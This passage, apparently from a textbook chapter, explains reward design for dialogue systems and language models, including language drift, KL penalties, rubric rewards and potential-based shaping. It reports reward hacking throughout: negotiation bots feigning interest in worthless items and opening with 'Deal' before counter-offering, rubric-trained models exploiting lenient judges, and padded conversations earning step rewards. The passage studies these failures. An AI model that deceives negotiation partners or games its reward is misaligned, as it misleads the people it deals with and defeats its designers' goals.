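r₂ also fails to penalize some repetition because it compares only consecutive turns by the same speaker. In one conversation, the bots kept asking each other's name and age, each cycling through three lines ("How old are you?", "Daniel.", "Twelve. What's your name?"). The same term can also reward changing the subject. If the cosine between two turns falls from 0.9 to 0.1, r₂ rises from 0.11 to 2.30. The bot did sometimes move to less relevant topics. Li and colleagues concluded that a manually defined reward can't cover everything that makes a conversation good, and that ideally the reward would come from people.

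### Rewarding only the result

A negotiation has an obvious score, so the designer can leave the conversation out of the reward. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had two players divide a few books, hats and balls by chatting. Each player had private values for the items, worth 10 points in total. The reward was the value of the items a player ended up with, or zero if there was no deal. A network first learned to imitate 5,808 human negotiations and was then trained against a fixed copy of itself.

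Practice raised the network's average score against a copy of itself from 5.4 to 7.1. Its average against people fell from 4.7 to 4.3, because fewer negotiations ended in a deal (67.3 per cent, down from 76.5). The trained network tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. The copy eventually gave in, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

Reinforcement learning did fairly little damage to the model's English. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts human text, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. To protect the English, Lewis and colleagues made one imitation update after every four reinforcement learning updates and kept the practice partner fixed. Training both sides together had led the language away from human usage, because the two networks only had to be intelligible to each other.

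The systems sometimes negotiated in bad faith. The strongest version, which also planned ahead by simulating the rest of the conversation, sometimes opened a message with "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. The networks also learned to feign interest in a worthless item so that they could "concede" it later, a tactic that nobody had designed and that the reward did not penalize.

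Strub, de Vries and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end optimization of goal-driven and visually grounded dialogue systems*, used an even barer reward. In their game, GuessWhat?!, one player asks yes-or-no questions to find out which object in a picture the other player has in mind. The questioner's reward was

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final guess is the right object} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

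They kept the reward this simple on purpose, since extra terms might have changed which policy was best. Separate networks, trained on human games and then fixed, answered the questions and made the guess. On new pictures, success rose from 45.0 to 62.0 per cent of the human rate, or from roughly 38 to 52 games in a hundred. The number of different words in the questions fell from 2,893 to 1,194, and some questions left out small words, as in "Is a glove?" and "Is it girl in white?" The answering network replied to these anyway, so the reward did not penalize the missing words.

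Reinforcement learning explains at most part of the monotony, since the imitation network was also repetitive when it always chose its most probable question. It used only 512 different words and in one game asked "Is it a ball?" four times in a row. The questioner trained with reinforcement learning also learned to stop after 4.1 questions on average, although the reward did not penalize extra questions, because extra ones with unreliable answers made the guess worse.

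### Separating the decision from the wording

A reward that ignores language did far more damage in Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*. They trained networks on MultiWOZ, a collection of human conversations on topics such as trains, hotels and restaurants. The reward was success, meaning that the system had recommended something suitable and given all the information the user asked for. The table lists success alongside perplexity and BLEU, a score out of 100 for how much the wording overlaps with what a human said at the same point.

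| System | Success | BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word, before reinforcement learning | 61.0% | 18.9 | 3.98 |
| Word by word, after | 79.1% | 1.4 | 17.11 |
| Latent actions, before | 57.4% | 19.1 | 4.05 |
| Latent actions, after | 79.2% | 12.8 | 5.22 |

Humans succeeded 82.3 per cent of the time, so the word-by-word system was nearly as good as a person on the rewarded measure. But its replies were strings of train numbers, places and days, because the scoring program only checked for the right items. Users couldn't object to these replies during training, which replayed recorded conversations where the user's next line was the same whatever the system said.

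The remedy was to restrict the action space. The system first picks a code z, and a second network, the decoder, turns the code into a sentence. The probability of a reply x in context c is then

$$p(x \mid c) = p(x \mid z)\,p(z \mid c)$$

The code consists of ten symbols with 20 possible values each. That still allows about 10¹³ messages, but the system makes one decision per turn instead of one per word. Reinforcement learning changes only how the system picks the code and leaves the decoder as it was after imitation training. The codes are somewhat like the old menu of moves, except that the network learns them from data. They are called *latent actions* because nobody labels them. BLEU still fell from 19.1 to 12.8, which shows that the wording was not completely preserved, though BLEU also falls when a reply gives different information from the human's.

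Zhao and colleagues also tested the older remedy of mixing in imitation. On MultiWOZ, one imitation update per hundred improved the word-by-word system's language but held back its success rate. In the books-and-hats negotiation, they used the same ratio as Lewis and colleagues, one in four, but the word-by-word system still ended up with only five different sentences across all the test scenarios. The latent-action system used 202 and scored almost as well (7.27 points against 7.61). The word-by-word system had learned to insist on the hat and the ball until the simulated partner yielded. Keeping the partner fixed therefore only partly protects the language, because the system can still learn to exploit the partner's weaknesses.

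### Measuring and limiting the drift

Researchers call this decay *language drift*. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for the gradual loss of both grammar and meaning in a system trained only to complete its task. Meaning is hard to check in an open conversation, so Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, built a game in which they could measure it. One network translates a French sentence into English, and a second translates the English into German. The first network's reward is the probability that the second assigns to the correct German sentence, whether or not the message between them is actually English.

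| Training | BLEU of the English | BLEU of the German |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second network learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn, German result only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both learn, plus a language-model term | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Both learn, plus language-model and image terms | 26.24 | 27.86 |

Most of the improvement in German came from training the second network, which needed no drift at all. Letting the English decay added only about two points. The fourth row uses the reward

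$$R = \log p_B(\text{German} \mid \text{English}) + \beta \log p_{LM}(\text{English})$$

where p_B is the second network's probability, p_LM is the probability of the message under a language model trained on ordinary English, and β is a weight set by the designer. This improved the English and the German together. But a language model checks only whether a sentence is plausible. "Democracy is a political system" is excellent English and a useless message about two elephants and a lion. The image term deals with this by rewarding a message that another network can match to the right picture.

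A close relative of the language-model term is now common in the training of chat models. It penalises distance from a reference model, usually the network as it stood before reinforcement learning:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π(y | x) is the current policy's probability of giving reply y to prompt x. Averaged over the policy's own replies, the logarithm is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The language-model term alone is highest for a network that always produces the most likely sentence. The ratio also lowers the reward for replies that the policy produces too predictably, which protects variety. The designer still has to choose β, since too small a value lets the language drift and too large a value prevents the system from learning much.

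Lu and colleagues addressed drift without adding a term to the reward. They periodically copied the system, trained the copy on the task, and had the original imitate the copy's sentences. This reduced drift and improved task completion in their two test games.

Drift has since reappeared in the reasoning text that language models write before an answer. In mathematics and coding, the reward often checks only the final answer, so the reasoning text is in the same position as the English message in the translation game. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, defined drift as the KL divergence between human language and the model's output, averaged over prompts:

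$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

They proved that imitation training keeps this quantity below a fixed limit, while training on answers alone allows it to grow without limit. In their experiments, drift appeared mainly when the model had to learn a kind of task it could not already do.

Sullivan and Koller also proved that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. This result depends largely on the definition of drift, a divergence that becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything a person might write. Because people write wrong answers, a model that was always right, in flawless English, would count as having drifted infinitely far. The theorem therefore doesn't show that good English and good answers are incompatible. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the answers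 alone can account for the drift in the theorem, and that it doesn't show how much drift practical training needs. There is some practical evidence of a trade-off, since DeepSeek's developers found that a penalty for mixing languages made their model's reasoning more readable but its results worse. The constraint helped in the translation game, which is compatible with the theorem because the theorem concerns the best possible policy, and a constraint can still help training that would otherwise stop far short of it.

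### Turning written criteria into a number

None of these rewards could assess whether an answer to an open question was correct, safe and clear. The current form of the hand-written reward attempts this with a *rubric*, a list of written criteria for a reply. A language model acts as judge and decides which criteria the reply meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, computed the reward as a weighted share:

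$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here c_j is 1 if the reply y meets criterion j and 0 if not, and w_j is its weight. With a single criterion for the right answer, the formula reduces to the GuessWhat?! reward.

One example is the question of how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood over the first four hours. A formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the safe course is to start with about 150. A reply could calculate 780 correctly, note that the condition is severe and calls for caution, and still recommend all 780.

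| Criterion, shortened | Label | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | Essential | 1.0 | yes |
| Recommends about 150 units | Essential | 1.0 | no |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | Important | 0.7 | no |
| Shows the sum, then notes the lower dose | Important | 0.7 | only the sum |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 | yes |
| Notes severe acidosis that calls for caution | Optional | 0.3 | yes |
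| Mentions the risk of overcorrecting | Pitfall | 0.9 | no |

A strict judge gives this reply 2.0 out of 5.3, or 0.38. A lenient judge that accepts half of the fourth criterion gives it 0.51. In both cases a dangerous recommendation receives a substantial part of the reward, because under these weights it counts as one or two missing items among several.

Gunjal and colleagues set the four weights by hand, but language models wrote a separate list of criteria for each question, guided by a reference answer. They tested the trained models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. In one comparison, a model trained with rubrics scored 35.9 per cent, compared with 23.9 for a model trained on a judge's overall rating from 1 to 10. Training with rubrics written by humans worked about as well, with a score of 34.8. When language models wrote the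 rubrics without reference answers, the score was only 32.0, close to the 31.7 for a model trained on a judge's direct ratings of replies against the reference answer. Using one generic list for every question also produced worse results than using a separate list for each.

The hand-set weights mattered little. Removing the labels, and with them the weights, gave 38.8 per cent, against 37.2 for the full rubric. The best results came from showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score, without explicit weights. Removing the pitfall criteria made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suspected this was because language models are poor at anticipating mistakes.

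These tests scored individual replies, and Gunjal and colleagues listed dialogue among the areas that still needed testing. HealthBench also uses rubrics to score replies, so training a model on rubrics prepares it for that kind of test.

### When the score rises and the replies get worse

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated errors by the judge from faults in the rubric. They trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and checked the results with a panel of three more capable models. On medical criteria, the weak judge agreed with the panel 83 per cent of the time before training, but training reinforces whatever earns credit, including credit given in error. Every 25 steps, they checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. With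 the weak judge, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent, while with the strong judge it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

The mistakes resembled the lenient verdict on the bicarbonate sum. In 36 per cent of cases the judge treated a partly met criterion as fully met. In most of the others it gave credit for something the reply only implied, or for being on the right topic. The choice of judge also affects the final model. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained models with five different judges, keeping everything else the same, and the models' scores differed widely. Averaging the judges' scores was no better than using the best judge alone. Giving confident judges more weight and ignoring replies on which the judges disagreed strongly worked better.

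A stronger judge can't fix a flawed rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare replies a model gave before and after it was trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it had the medical rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when it didn't. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 after training, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

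The likely reason is that 90.2 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded a reply for containing something and only 8.6 per cent for being correct or avoiding a fault. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead or ramble. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that rewards advising the user to see a healthcare provider, which a model can satisfy by adding the same disclaimer to every reply.

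The panel consisted of language models, each setting was trained only once, and the link between the rubrics' imbalance and the worse replies is a correlation. Still, the result weakens the earlier evidence from HealthBench, where 76.1 per cent of the weight also goes to criteria that reward the presence of something. Training on written criteria doesn't always make replies longer. In *Autorubric* (2026), a model trained on expert-written criteria for following instructions met all of them in 30 of 81 test replies, up from 21, and its replies became a third shorter.

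Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, object that any rubric rewards only what its writers thought, or were prompted, to include. They add that psychiatrists agree poorly when they rate language models' replies, even with a shared rubric. Li and colleagues had made much the same complaint about their three terms ten years earlier.

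### Reading and amending a rubric

The advantage of a rubric is that anyone can read it. The three terms of the chatbot's reward depend on the inner workings of trained networks, and a developer can't easily tell why a reply scored 0.38. With the bicarbonate rubric the reason is on the page, and so is the place for a correction. Mahmoud and colleagues use a version of the formula that allows negative weights:

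$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j c_j + \sum_{w_j<0} |w_j|(1-c_j)}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

Suppose a doctor adds the criterion "recommends the full dose at once" with a weight of −5. Under the strict judge, the dangerous reply's score falls from 0.38 to 0.19, and a perfect reply still scores 1. But a blank reply, which used to score 0, now scores 0.49 because it doesn't recommend the full dose. If the model can only choose between a blank reply and an attempt that is either perfect or dangerous, the blank reply has the higher expected reward once more than 64 per cent of attempts would be dangerous. This is the same problem as the telephone system's early goodbye, but the doctor can at least calculate this threshold before training starts.

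Developers have begun to automate such corrections. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a method that splits broad criteria into narrower ones and removes those that overlap or favour worse responses. In training on WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and a chatbot, the method raised the reward by up to 160 per cent, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for earlier rubrics. The gains carried over to a hard version of HealthBench, which matters because, as the medical results show, a higher reward is not in itself an improvement. *RubricArmor* (2026) also repairs rubrics before training begins, and contrasts this with Rubric Dropout, which omits a random part of the rubric at each step so that the model never trains on the same list twice.

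Repairs made before training can only address faults that a person or program foresees. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies unforeseen faults in a test bed, planting known biases in the judge and observing how training exploits them. Baldo and colleagues have a language model write new penalties during training.

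## Adding guidance at each turn: reward shaping

A system that learns from the 20 points for a successful call must first succeed by chance. Until then it loses one point every turn, whether the turn helps or not, so it can't tell a useful question from a pointless one. Even after the first success, it takes several more successful calls for the credit to reach the opening question. Kwan and colleagues note that the problem is worse for longer tasks. Booking and paying for a hotel room takes more turns than finding a restaurant, so the reward comes later and less often. Real users also tend to lose interest in a system that keeps failing while it learns.

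Designers can often recognize progress long before a call ends. Reward shaping uses that knowledge to add a reward F to the main reward R at each turn, so the system trains on R + F. It is hard to find an F that speeds up learning without changing the system's final behavior.

### A bonus that backfires

Suppose a designer wants the system to check what it has heard, and adds two points whenever the caller confirms a value. Each confirmation takes one turn, which loses a point, so it gains one point overall, even when the system is asking for the tenth time whether the caller said Chinese. If a call can last 25 turns and there is no discount, the best policy is to ask for the food and the area, ask for confirmation 21 times, and then offer a restaurant and give the number in the last two turns. That call returns 37 points, compared with 18 for a call that confirms each value once. Real callers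 would hang up long before the end, but a simulated user that always answers politely would stay on the line.

Much the same thing happened in the 1990s with a program that rode a simulated bicycle. Its developers, Randløv and Alstrøm, rewarded it for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point and collected the bonus whenever the circle took it towards the goal (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides).

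### Paying for progress

The standard remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which should be higher in more promising states. The extra reward is the change in potential from one state to the next, adjusted for the discount:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

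Over a call of T turns, nearly everything in the sum of these extra rewards cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

For three turns, the sum is (γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + (γ²Φ₂ − γΦ₁) + (γ³Φ₃ − γ²Φ₂). The system gains each middle potential when it enters a state and loses the same amount when it leaves. If G is the return under the main reward, the shaped return is therefore

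$$G' = G + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The system has no influence over the state in which a call starts, so if the designer sets the potential at the end of the call to zero, shaping lowers the return of every policy by the same amount. The differences between the policies' returns don't change, so the best policy is still the best and a nearly optimal policy is still nearly optimal.

In the restaurant call, let Φ be twice the number of slots the caller has confirmed, again with no discount. Confirming the food raises Φ from 0 to 2 and earns two points. Confirming it again leaves Φ unchanged and earns nothing, so the system only loses a point for the turn. When the call ends, Φ drops from 4 to 0 and the system gives back all four points.

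| Successful call | Main reward only | Plus 2 per confirmation | Plus change in Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 turns, no confirmations | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 turns, each value confirmed once | 14 | 18 | 14 |
| 25 turns, 21 confirmations | −5 | 37 | −5 |

The bonus gives the system points early, when they help it to learn, and takes them back before the call is over. With a discount below 1, points taken back later would count for less than the points given earlier, so the formula makes up the difference by deducting points at each turn while the system holds a positive potential. At γ = 0.9, a system whose potential stays at 4 from one turn to the next receives 0.9 × 4 − 4, or −0.4 points. A designer who leaves γ out of the formula while discounting the return loses the guarantee.

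Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some Markov decision process, unless the designer knows more about the process. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, showed that even if the designer can rule out certain moves between states, only potential-based shaping is always safe, provided that the system might be able to choose among the moves that remain. A bonus of another form may still be harmless in a particular telephone service, but to prove it the designer would have to know how callers respond to each action, which the system is supposed to learn by trial and error.

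### Why the potential must end at zero

Suppose the designer forgets to reset the potential when the call ends. The call that confirms each value once now keeps its four points and returns 18, while the call without confirmations returns 16. The system learns to confirm both values every time, even when the confirmations are not worth the extra turns. This fault is much harder to notice than the 21 confirmations because the system doesn't ask for the same confirmation twice.

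Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an extreme case with two possible endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Unless the discount is very steep, the program learns to choose the ending with no reward. Grześ had earlier suggested setting the extra reward for the last step to zero, but found that this does not solve the problem because the program keeps the extra reward from earlier steps. Instead, the potential of the last state has to be zero, which usually makes the last extra reward negative.

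The rule applies however the call ends. If the system confirms both values and then hangs up, it must lose the four points. If a turn limit cuts the call off, the state at the cut-off counts as a last state and needs a potential of zero, even though the same state keeps its ordinary potential in calls that continue. Programmers can easily overlook this because they may think of the turn limit as a simulator setting rather than as part of the task.

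### Choosing a potential

The theorem allows any potential, including a useless one. Klassen explains that the ideal choice is the *optimal value*, the expected return from a state if the system acts as well as possible from then on. In the four-turn restaurant call, it is 16 at the start, 17 once the system knows the food, 18 once it also knows the area, and 19 after the offer. Each good question raises the potential by one point, which offsets the one-point penalty for the turn. The last turn earns 19 points from the main reward and loses 19 when the potential drops to zero. Every correct action therefore scores 0, while asking for the food a second time scores −1 and hanging up at the start scores −17. The system can judge each action without waiting for the end of the call.

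However, anyone who knew the optimal values would already know the best policy. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) calls this circular and proposes a learned substitute for the unknown values. Designers can also use a rough estimate. Klassen describes an experiment by Ng and colleagues in which a program had to collect numbered flags in order. The potential depended on how many flags the program had collected and roughly how many steps a direct route to the goal would take. In a telephone system, the number of filled slots could serve as the estimate.

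When the system keeps its Q values in a table, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting those values at Φ(s) instead of zero. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, credits the proof to Wiewiora (2003). The potential can't change the final result because enough experience will correct any starting guess, but a bad potential still does harm because the system has to unlearn a bad guess. The equivalence may fail for neural networks, because a network's starting values affect all its later updates. *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2019) points this out for one learning method.

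### When the system is unsure of its state

A telephone system has only a belief b about its state, but the potential can be a function of that belief:

$$F(b_t,a_t,b_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(b_{t+1})-\Phi(b_t)$$

*Reward Shaping with Recurrent Neural Networks for Speeding up On-Line Policy Learning* (Su, Vandyke and colleagues, 2015) credits Eck and colleagues (2015) with the proof for this case. The potentials cancel as before. Suppose Φ(b) is twice the probability of the most likely food, and hearing "Chinese" once raises that probability from 0.50 to 0.78. With no discount, the system earns 0.56 points. Hearing "Chinese" again raises the probability to 0.92 and earns about 0.3 more. Unlike a fixed bonus for each confirmation, this bonus shrinks as the system becomes surer.

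When two states look the same to the system, the best policy may be to choose actions partly at random. Xiao and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy in this case too. This result is relevant to language models because they also generate replies partly at random.

### A faster route to the wrong policy

Shaping through a potential preserves the best policy under the main reward, whether or not that reward is a good one. The hasty restaurant policy, which skipped the read-back, scored 16 on the proxy and the careful one scored 15. If the designer uses a potential to add two points for a read-back, those points are subtracted at the end of the call and the careful policy still scores 15. Similarly, with the poor recogniser, the cost function in Levin and colleagues' date system favoured hanging up on every caller, and no potential would change that. A good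 potential might even help the system learn that policy faster.

A designer who wants read-backs for their own sake therefore has to change the main reward. Shaping is appropriate only if the designer is satisfied with the behaviour the main reward favours and wants the system to learn it faster. Designers add bonuses for both reasons, and it isn't always clear which applies. If a designer would object to the system dropping the encouraged behaviour once it could succeed without it, that behaviour is part of the goal.

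### Guidance from social cues

A caller who says "No, beer please!" has given the system some feedback well before the end of the call. In 2013 Ferreira and Lefèvre, in *On the use of social signal for reward shaping in reinforcement learning*, turned this kind of reaction into a hand-written potential for a tourist-information system. The main reward was again 20 points for success and minus one per turn. The potential was a rating of the caller's reaction on a five-point scale from −1 (strongly negative) to 1 (strongly positive). If the rating rose from 0.5 to 1, the extra reward with their discount of 0.95 was

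$$0.95 \times 1 - 0.5 = 0.45$$

They also gave the social reward a weight of four, so that it would count for something next to the 20 points.

The experiment used a simulator in place of human callers, and a formula calculated the rating from the simulator's own record of the call. Positive cues included filled slots and a caller about to say yes, while negative cues included a caller about to say no, a long list of things still to say, and having to repeat something. Ferreira and Lefèvre set the weights of these cues by intuition, to match the reaction of an average user.

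Averaged over 50 training runs, the shaped system needed about 100 dialogues to match the unshaped system's performance after 200. Using only negative cues worked slightly better than no shaping and using only positive cues slightly worse, but both differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Random ratings gave the worst results.

They then made the task harder by having the simulator garble 20 per cent of what callers meant and misreport the outcome of one call in ten. They also reversed some of the social cues, to imitate the errors a camera or microphone would often make with a real caller. The table gives the results after 400 training dialogues, measured by the main reward.

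| Share of cues reversed | Average return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 10.24 | 91.1% |
| None | 11.77 | 93.4% |
| 20% | 11.28 | 92.5% |
| 30% | 10.80 | 91.7% |
| 50% | 10.06 | 89.3% |

Shaping still seemed to help when 20 per cent of the cues were wrong. At 50 per cent the cues carried no information, and the result was about the same as without shaping, given the spread between runs. This is roughly what the theorem predicts, but it doesn't rule out worse performance during training. With 40 per cent of the cues reversed, the shaped system was slightly ahead after 400 dialogues but behind after 200, even though shaping is supposed to improve early learning.

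The larger doubt is whether real users' cues would be as informative. Reversing some of the cues at random is a mild test, because the rest still came from a record of exactly what the caller wanted and how much of it the system had provided. A real face reveals much less, and people may frown for reasons unrelated to the system. Ferreira and Lefèvre said that the method needed trials with real users, and suggested starting with a cooperative one, such as the designer, who would nod or shake their head through the first 100 or 200 conversations. They later ran trials in which people talked to a robot, and reported in *Reinforcement-learning based dialogue system for human–robot interactions with socially-inspired rewards* (2015) that these also supported the method.

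Their 2013 description doesn't set the potential to zero at the end of a call. Completing the task was one of the positive cues, so a successful call probably ended with a high rating and a failed one with a lower rating. If the system kept that last rating, success was worth a few points more than 20. This changes the goal, although most designers would probably not object.

### Learning the potential from simulated calls

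The ratings depended on the caller's goal, which a live system does not know. Su and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to supply the potential for a system that helped people find restaurants in Cambridge. After each exchange, the network received the system's belief, the latest user and system actions, and the turn number, and produced a number r_t. Training adjusted the network so that these numbers added up to the return R of the whole dialogue, by reducing the squared error

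$$\Big(R-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big)^2$$

For a four-turn call with a return of 16, the network could output 4, 4, 4 and 4, or 1, 2, 5 and 8, since both sets add up to 16. A single call isn't enough to tell which turns deserve the credit, but over thousands of calls the network can learn which situations tend to go with high returns.

The training dialogues came from a simulated user, and a program scored each one. Su and colleagues trained three network designs on 18,000 dialogues and again on 1,000. One design predicted returns about as well from 1,000 dialogues as from 18,000. They took this as a sign that people could score the dialogues instead, which would make the simulator unnecessary.

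They then compared three ways of training a policy against the simulated user over the first 1,000 dialogues. Policies learned fastest with the network's potential, more slowly with a hand-written potential from Ferreira and Lefèvre, and most slowly with the main reward alone. The network's potential outperformed the hand-written one even though the latter had the advantage of access to the user's goal.

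For the final test, Su and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small tasks for pay. One system learned from the main reward alone, and the other also received the shaping reward. Both started with a random policy and trained for 400 dialogues, and they averaged the results over three policies of each kind. The shaped system learned faster early in training, when callers suffer most from a bad policy.

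This is better evidence than a simulation, but three policies of each kind give only a rough idea of the size of the benefit. Su and colleagues also acknowledged that the simulator that produced the network's training data could have trained the policy directly, before any real person had to talk to it. They hoped that a network trained on one topic would be useful for others, where no simulator existed, and left that for later work.

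They also trained the outputs as shares of the return but used them as a potential, which should behave more like a running total. In the call with outputs of 4, 4, 4 and 4, the change from one turn to the next is zero (ignoring the discount), so the shaping reward gives no encouragement in the middle of a call that is going perfectly. A potential equal to the running total (4, 8, 12 and 16) would add four points at each turn until the final repayment. Shaping helped anyway, perhaps because the outputs tended to rise as calls went well, but a running total might have worked better.

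Su and colleagues contrasted their method with a 2014 proposal by El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin, which spread experts' scores over the turns and so changed the goal.

### Does the guarantee cover a learned potential?

The theorem for beliefs assumes that the potential depends only on the belief. Su and colleagues' network also receives the turn number and the system's action, so it isn't obvious that the theorem applies.

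The turn number is harmless. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, describe a result of Devlin and Kudenko (2012) for potentials that change over time:

$$F_{t+1}(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s')-\Phi_t(s)$$

The terms still cancel as long as the system loses the same amount on leaving a state that it gained on entering it.

Actions are more troublesome. If the potential depends on the action that the system is about to take, then the opening term Φ(s₀, a₀) is no longer fixed in advance, because the system chooses a₀. The same happens at every later choice. In general, the shaped value of an action is

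$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a)-\Phi(s,a)$$

Suppose that offering a restaurant now is worth 18 points and checking again is worth 17. A designer correctly favours the offer and gives it a potential of 2, against 0 for the check. Shaping subtracts these potentials from the learned values, leaving 16 for the offer and 17 for the check, so the advice leads the system to check again. The usual correction is to add the potential, Φ(s, a), back whenever the system compares actions, which restores the values to 18 and 17.

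That correction works for a system that compares Q values. It is less useful for language models, which usually learn by adjusting the probabilities of their replies directly. Xiao and colleagues showed that an action-dependent potential biases these adjustments. Adding the missing terms back to each return removes the bias, but it also removes the shaping, so the system learns exactly as it would have without advice. Xiao and colleagues instead built the advice into a method that also learns value estimates during training.

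Whether Su and colleagues needed the correction depends on which action the network's inputs included. They extracted these inputs once per exchange, meaning a system turn plus the user's answer. If the action is the one that opened the exchange, it has already been taken when the system makes its next choice. The potential then depends only on the history of the call, and the potentials cancel, provided that the potential before the first exchange is a constant. If it is the action that the system is about to take, the guarantee fails without the correction, and they describe none. They don't set the final potential to zero either. As described, the method therefore falls outside the theorem, although setting the final potential to zero and using only past actions would fix this. The trials can't show whether shaping changed the best policy, because they measured how quickly the policies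 improved, and a slight change in the best policy would hardly show after 400 dialogues.

Su and colleagues finished training their network before they used it. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed learning the potential at the same time as the policy, which would let a designer turn any kind of advice into a potential. They believed that shaping would not change which policy was best if the potential started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues, who included Harutyunyan, later found a mistake in the proof. After the other shaping terms cancel, the potential at the moment of choice remains, and by then learning has moved it away from zero. They corrected the method, but the corrected version no longer sped up learning, even with good advice.

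A simpler proposal is to let the advice strongly influence the system's choices at the start of training, then gradually reduce its weight to zero. The advice can take any form, including two points for every confirmation, because the last stage of training uses only the main reward. The designer still has to decide how fast to fade the advice. If it fades too quickly, it may not help, and if it fades too slowly, the system spends much of its training on habits it will have to unlearn.

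### Scoring each turn of a language model

A chat model that talks with a customer for 20 turns and receives one score at the end has the same problem as the telephone system. Developers can have a second model score every turn. Much of the experience with this comes from mathematics, where a *process reward model* scores each step of a solution and an *outcome reward model* scores only the whole solution. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish two kinds of step score. Some judge whether the step itself is correct, and others estimate how likely it is to lead to a correct answer. When the main reward counts only success, the chance of success is close to the ideal potential, so these estimates could be used for potential-based shaping. Whether they leave the goal unchanged depends on how the developer combines them.

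Suppose a chat model handles airline requests and receives a reward of 1 if it resolves the request and 0 if it does not. A second model initially estimates the chance of success at 0.5 and updates its estimate after each turn except the last, when the outcome is known. The table compares three conversations.

| Conversation | Estimates | Outcome | Outcome plus estimates | Outcome plus changes in estimate | Lowest score |
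|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved in 4 turns | 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 | 1 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Resolved in 5 turns, after bad news | 0.6, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Unresolved after 10 turns | 0.6, then 0.7 eight times | 0 | 6.2 | −0.5 | 0 |

Adding the estimates to the outcome reward changes the goal. The conversation that went nowhere scores highest, because the model received 0.7 points on each of eight turns just for seeming to be on track. The confirmation bonus has the same problem, except that here a language model assigns the points.

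The last column scores the whole conversation by its lowest score, counting the outcome as the final one. This follows a proposal by Cheng and colleagues for scoring the steps of a model's reasoning. Yang and colleagues report that Cheng's team traced one kind of reward hacking to summing step scores, and greatly reduced it by valuing each step at the lowest score still to come. In the example, this removes any benefit from padding a conversation. It also changes the goal, though in a different way. A model that has to tell a customer that a ticket is non-refundable gets 0.3, even if it then finds a good alternative. This could teach it to avoid giving bad news.

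Of these methods, only rewarding the changes in the estimate preserves the guarantee. It lowers the score of all three conversations by 0.5, so the two successes remain equal and one point ahead of the failure. The guarantee holds only if the estimate is zero at the end of every conversation and the scoring model does not change during one.

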